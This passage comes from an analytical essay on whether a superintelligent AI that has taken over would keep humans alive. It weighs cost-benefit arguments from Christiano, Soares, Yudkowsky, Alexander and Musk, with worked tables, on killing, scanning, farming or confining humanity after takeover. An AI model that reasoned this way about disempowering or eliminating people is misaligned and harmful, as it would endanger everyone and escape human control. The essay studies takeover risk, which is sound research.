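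Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should have estimated the amounts involved. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought the main disadvantage of sparing them was that the AI would have to industrialise more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, and that this delay would be closer to a month than a year.

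How much a month's delay matters depends on what the AI wants. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects under superintelligence, estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them passes out of reach each year. A patient AI that waited a month would then lose about one part in 48 billion of what it could reach. But an AI that discounted the future at 5 percent a year, as the government did in the valley example, would lose about 0.4 percent of the value of everything it did afterwards, which is roughly 200 million times as much. Few of the other assumptions about *c* matter as much as the AI's patience.

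Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Christiano points out that if several AIs were fighting, one that moved a few days faster might win a much larger share, although their combined resources would hardly change. If a month's delay raised a rival's chance of taking everything by one percentage point, *c* would be 1 percent. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such fights.

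### The danger that humans build a rival

Soares gives another reason for an indifferent AI to kill humans. People who have just built one superintelligence may be able to build a second, which could threaten the first even if people themselves could not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to ensure that no attempt succeeds.

This danger can easily matter more to the AI than the sunlight it would give up. If sparing humans gave them a one-in-a-billion chance of creating an AI that took everything, the first AI's expected loss would be a billionth of its resources, more than twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. The danger would also affect the comparison with the valley, because waiting would then carry its own irreversible risk, as protection does when its cost is sunk.

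Christiano answered that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to every person. The guards would use little energy compared with the people they guarded, and the AI would already need similar security against other threats.

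The two sides are partly describing different times. Guards take few resources for an AI that already controls the solar system, but a weaker AI may not have them yet. Christiano himself thought that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover because they had no other reliable way to protect themselves. Turchin agrees that a young AI is the most dangerous kind, and tries to persuade it that making itself indestructible would be safer than starting a war. He also points out that a young AI would still need people to keep its power stations running.

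Timing is a problem for the hedge argument. Quasi-option value is likely to be highest early on, when the AI has most to learn. But that is also when people are most able to threaten it, when the Earth makes up most of its resources, and when a few days may decide a conflict. Later, when sparing humans would require almost no sacrifice, the AI may have little left to learn.

### Why being cheap is not enough

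The table shows how large *p* must be for the AI to keep humans, for invented values of *g* and three possible costs. The first cost is the low end of Christiano's range, the second is the Earth's share of sunlight, and the third is a month's delay for the impatient AI.

| Gain if humans prove useful, as a share of the AI's resources | Cost of 1 in a trillion | Cost of 1 in 2.2 billion | Cost of 0.4 percent |
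|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 22 million | 40 percent |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,200 | never worthwhile |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 45 percent | never worthwhile |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

If keeping humans takes as small a share of the AI's resources as Christiano's smallest estimate, a very small chance (*p*) of a very small gain (*g*) is enough to justify it. This is the strength of the hedge argument, and nobody has to name in advance what use humans might have. But if *p* × *g* is zero, the AI should not spend even a trillionth of its resources on keeping them.

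Yudkowsky illustrates this point with Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who was then worth $170 billion. $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output, yet Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. He also could not buy everything that costs $77, since he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases. Yudkowsky and Soares add that hardly anyone gives sugar to the nearest anthill, although it would cost almost nothing. They write that an AI would use 800 gigawatts on humans only if it cared more about "that outcome or its consequences" than about anything else the power could achieve.

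That condition leaves room for a hedge, because a later use for humans would be one of the consequences of keeping them. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay made a related objection, that he had left out the value humans might have for trade and science. Soares replied that he was answering people who expected an indifferent AI to leave them alone. He accepted that an AI might sell stored copies of human minds to aliens, but did not think this was what most people mean by survival.

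Christiano's own hope rested mainly on the chance that an AI would slightly prefer human survival, a preference it might well acquire from contact with the civilisation that made it. He argued that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a slight preference could decide the matter. A slight preference for human deaths could decide it too. A self-interested AI, as defined here, has neither preference. Christiano's figures imply that such an AI could easily spare the resources to keep humans as a hedge, but they don't give it a reason to do so.

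A known use for humans would be a better reason to keep them than a possible one. In Thompson's model, humans produce things that the AI wants, and a patient AI with no rivals takes only part of their output because taking everything would leave it less to take later. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that cares little about the future and that humans can neither punish nor escape. Yudkowsky had already objected to arguments from trade. Two parties can both gain by trading even if one is better at everything, but the stronger party may gain more by taking the weaker one's land. For trade to be the better choice for the AI, humans would have to produce more of what it wants from their sunlight than it could produce itself, and he sees no reason to expect that. If he is right, only an undiscovered use could justify leaving humans that sunlight.

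*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a mature superintelligence would have no such use for humans, which puts *p* × *g* at zero. Turchin's estimate puts the value of humans at 1 percent or more of everything the AI has. At nearly all the resource requirements considered here, the two figures lead to opposite decisions about keeping humans, and neither comes with a calculation. The essay still expects humanity to survive, but only because AIs trained on human writing may care about it slightly.

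## What a superintelligence could still learn from living humans

The hedge argument works only if there is something about humans that the AI doesn't yet know, and if the AI couldn't get the same benefit from a recording of humans or from something it builds in their place. People who defend the argument don't have to name a use for humans.

### How long the AI stays uncertain

Miller and colleagues posted their letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, on March 18, 2023. One reader answered in the voice of an AI that wanted only to make squiggles, a goal as worthless to people as paperclips. Because humans use few resources, this AI would probably keep them in some form while it was unsure whether they could help. But finding its best strategy would be its top priority, and eventually it could think of everything. After that, humans would survive only if they actually helped it make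 squiggles.

An invented example shows roughly how long the uncertainty might protect people. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans have a use worth a millionth of the AI's resources. If the use exists, each century of research has an even chance of finding it. Keeping humans takes one part in 100 billion of the AI's resources per century. The AI then expects to gain 50 parts in 100 billion from the first century of research, 50 times what it uses to keep them. But each century without a discovery roughly halves the chance that there is anything to find. After six such centuries, keeping humans for a seventh would take more resources than the AI expects to gain.

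If keeping humans took a tenth as much, the AI would keep them for nine centuries instead of six. If it took the original amount but the AI learned a hundred times as fast, it would stop keeping them after 13 years. Reducing what it takes to keep people therefore gains them surprisingly little time. Some of the letter writers ask for no more time than this. Miller and colleagues wanted a few more centuries in which people could build machines to look for ways of being useful, and Chakrabarti asks only for a delay of perhaps hundreds of years.

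The example assumes that research can answer the question. An AI could not work out just by thinking how another civilisation would respond to it, and the nearest one might be millions of light years away. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens might be able to tell the original humans from ones the AI had created later, because they had picked up our radio signals or been watching the Earth. If so, the AI could not kill everyone and restore them when it needed them. The wait might be very long, but keeping humans alive would take a smaller share of the AI's resources as it expanded. For an AI that controlled a million stars like the Sun, the sunlight reaching the Earth would be about one part in 2.2 quadrillion of their output.

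Not knowing how aliens will respond is not by itself a reason to keep humans. If aliens were as likely to punish the AI for sparing its makers as to reward it, the two possibilities would cancel out. Chakrabarti expects a reward because an AI that had treated a weaker species well would look more trustworthy. Alex Beyman's counter-letter, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, gives reasons not to preserve humanity. He thinks that any aliens are more likely to be AIs, and that an AI could look for allies among those that had also escaped their makers' control.

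Chakrabarti suggests that humans could help an AI understand other evolved species, but humans are the only known species that evolved and built advanced technology. However long the AI studied them, it could not tell which of their features were typical of such species and which were accidents. Much of what humans could teach it on this subject might have to wait until it encountered another such species for comparison, and by then good records of humans might be as useful as living humans.

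Nobody can give an example of a use for humans that nobody has imagined. Chakrabarti's closest attempt is to suggest that human thinking may complement the AI's own, and that a few people among billions produce ideas very different from any before them. The AI could never prove that no unimagined use remained, but it would stop keeping humans once the chance of one was too small to justify the resources.

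### Records and scans

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another supplement to their book, they consider what it might do if it wanted to remember us. It could preserve people's brains or store a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run emulations (working digital copies of people), and any aliens who bought the records could do the same.

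Write *s* for the share of the gain that the AI could get without living humans. Living humans add only the remainder, so the AI should keep them when

*p* × *g* × (1 − *s*) > *c*

Suppose, as before, that *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *g* is one millionth of the AI's resources. If only living humans can provide the gain, keeping them alive is worth one billionth of those resources, or 1,000 parts per trillion. Leaving the Earth its sunlight takes about 450 parts per trillion, so the AI should keep humans alive. But if records can provide nine-tenths of the gain, living humans add only 100 parts per trillion, and the AI should scan everyone and take the sunlight.

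| Share of the gain available without living humans | What living humans add, in parts per trillion | Keep them at a cost of 450? | Keep them at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | yes | yes |
| 50 percent | 500 | yes | yes |
| 90 percent | 100 | no | yes |
| 99 percent | 10 | no | yes |
| 99.99 percent | 0.1 | no | no |

At the higher cost, the AI should keep living humans only if it could get less than about 55 percent of the gain without them. At the lower cost, Christiano's smallest estimate, the limit is 99.9 percent. People who disagree about the cost can therefore also disagree about how much records matter.

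Nobody can copy in advance everything that an unknown use might require, which is the best answer to the argument from records. A seed bank that stored locoweed without its fungus would lose the poison. Similarly, an AI that saved people's genomes and writings might later need something else about them. Scanning every atom in every person would avoid having to choose what to save, but it would miss anything that depended on people's surroundings unless the AI scanned those too. An AI that could scan a whole planet in such detail would probably be far advanced and have fewer questions left to answer. Records are therefore likely to be worst when the AI still has the most to learn, so it has a reason to keep people alive at least until it can make better records.

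A scan also answers new questions only if the AI runs it as a simulation. If the AI needed an exact simulation, and running it took more than the 100 watts a human body uses, it would save energy by studying a living person instead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that an AI would need exact simulations. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he compares simpler ones to the citizens of the computer game SimCity, who consist of little more than their preferences about traffic. Such simulations might reveal general patterns in how societies behave, but they would leave out whatever the programmer had not thought to include.

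### Better substitutes

The AI might instead build something that does the job better than humans. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values symmetry. It wouldn't need to keep people around for their roughly symmetrical bodies or the car wheels they make, because it could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical objects, or into factories that made such objects faster. Even if it valued some peculiar kind of symmetry that humans had in abundance, it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of an AI that values truth or beauty, but that people find this harder to see because the words sound nicer.

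In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares applies this reasoning to trade. He expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He suggests that people still keep cows partly because nobody knows how to reassemble a cow's parts into something more useful. Horses lost that protection when cars replaced them, and their numbers fell dramatically.

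These comparisons are most convincing when the use is already known. A farmer who wants eggs can breed a hen that lays more of them, but an AI that doesn't know what it will want from humans would not know which human properties a substitute had to share.

A substitute for humans could also fail if their usefulness depended on their history. For example, another civilisation might want to deal with the species that built the AI, and might recognise an imitation. Humans could also require less work than a substitute, because they already exist and the AI would have to design the alternative. That advantage would shrink as the AI became better at design.

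An AI preparing for unknown needs could take the resources it would spend on people and create many new kinds of mind instead, each with some chance of proving useful. Humans would then be like one more plant species in a search for drugs, adding little if another mind could do the same job. They would still have the advantage of having evolved, since minds the AI designed might all share the same blind spots. This advantage would be smaller if the AI could also evolve new minds in simulation.

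The share *s* covers substitutes as well as records. If records supplied 80 percent of the gain and substitutes supplied 80 percent of the rest, *s* would be 96 percent. In the example, living humans would then add 40 parts per trillion, less than a tenth of what the AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

### Whether a curious AI would want to watch

Elon Musk has made a popular version of the argument that an AI would keep people for what it could learn from them. When he presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought such an AI would favour humanity because people make the Earth far more interesting than Mars.

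In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Musk described the choice in much the same terms as the hedge argument. An AI that eliminated humanity would gain a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, but it would lose "the information associated with humanity" and never see how people might have developed. Musk claimed only that an AI with such a goal was more likely to spare humans, not that they would be safe.

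Elon Musk made the argument again in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on October 20, 2026. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), he compared humans living with a superintelligence to chimpanzees living with humans. People usually leave chimpanzees in the forest alone, and he thought an AI might have just as little interest in controlling people. If it was curious about life and the universe, it might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to other planets.

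Patel objected that even if humans are more interesting than rocks, an AI might be able to make something more interesting from the same atoms. Musk replied that a slightly larger number of identical robots would be less interesting than humanity. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. He also doubted that leaving people alone would be the best way to get anything interesting out of them. If the AI wanted to know humanity's future, it could most easily do so by preventing humanity from developing any further.

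Alexander had answered the 2023 version by observing that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually harms the flies. Curiosity also runs out. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they found out, they returned to other experiments, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. After a thousand years of watching people flourish, an AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting. Alexander predicted that it would scan everyone, destroy their bodies, run simulations until it understood the general principles, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

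He also doubted that developers could give an AI the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. They can reward behaviour that looks curious, but several different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explored eagerly might really want complete knowledge of the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system, since nothing would be left that it didn't know.

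Humanity could be worth the Earth's sunlight without being the most interesting thing in the universe, a standard Musk's critics sometimes set. The Sun's output amounts to about 2.2 billion portions of that size. An AI that valued variety and learned less from each additional portion it used on the same subject might well use one on humanity. An AI that wanted only paperclips would see no benefit in variety, since the last portion would make as many paperclips as the first.

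Even so, an AI could study humanity without leaving eight billion people free on Earth. It would compare leaving them free with ways of learning the same things that take fewer resources, such as Alexander's tanks and simulations.

### Many weak reasons

Carl Shulman objected that Soares had left out the value of humans for trade and science. He also mentioned the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. None of these reasons had to be strong, because he agreed with Christiano that sparing people would take few resources.

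Weak reasons can also add up, because keeping humans takes the same resources however many uses the AI finds for them. In the example, a single possible use made living humans worth 40 parts per trillion after allowing for records and substitutes. Twelve separate uses with the same odds and gain would together be worth 480, slightly more than the Earth's share of sunlight. Someone who dismisses trade, science and every other use one at a time may therefore overlook a total that matters.

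But weak reasons to kill people add up too. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that humans build a rival that takes everything would outweigh all twelve uses. Shulman thought the AI could guard against this with few resources. His argument therefore depends on security, as well as the sunlight and space people need, taking little of what the AI has.

### How many people, and in what conditions

Beyman accepts that an AI might want some humans as a hedge, but he thinks a few thousand would be enough, just as people can conserve three-toed sloths without keeping a billion of them. The AI could keep the humans in a space habitat and turn off the life support if they caused trouble. If it only wanted to study something peculiar to biological brains, such as dreams or hallucinations, it could keep brains without bodies.

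Whether a few thousand people would be enough depends on how rare the useful property is. If 1 person in 1,000 has it, a random group of 5,000 will almost certainly include someone who does. If only 1 in a million has it, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent, and the AI would need roughly five million people to be equally sure. Chakrabarti's rare thinkers are a reason to keep a larger population than Beyman has in mind. But an AI with records of everyone could choose or clone the rare individuals if it knew what to look for. The case for keeping billions is strongest if the property is rare and impossible to recognise in advance.

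Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that had a use for humans would keep them in something like a farm. Hens are still the most efficient way to produce eggs, and this has been bad for them, because the cheapest way to get the most eggs is to keep hens in very unpleasant conditions. Farmers have also bred some meat chickens with breasts too large for the birds to walk. Some people press farms to treat chickens better, but only because they care about the chickens as well as the eggs, and a self-interested AI has no such concern for people.

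Farming is a less exact comparison when the AI doesn't yet know how people will be useful. Poison frogs lose their toxins in captivity, and captive people might also lose whatever would have made them useful. An AI that considered this might leave one community free in case freedom turned out to matter. It would have a similar reason to keep other groups isolated or hungry. Alexander imagines a curious AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. An AI that is unsure how people will be useful has a reason to keep them in varied conditions, but that doesn't give it a reason to make those conditions good.

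Supporting people would also take more resources if they were free. Beyman points out that a free population could keep growing and would want to settle other worlds. At 1 percent growth a year, eight billion people would become about 170 trillion in a thousand years. Birth rates might fall on their own, as they have in many rich countries, though Beyman doubts this would continue if an AI provided for everyone's children. If birth rates did not stay low, a self-interested AI would probably limit births long before the population grew that large.
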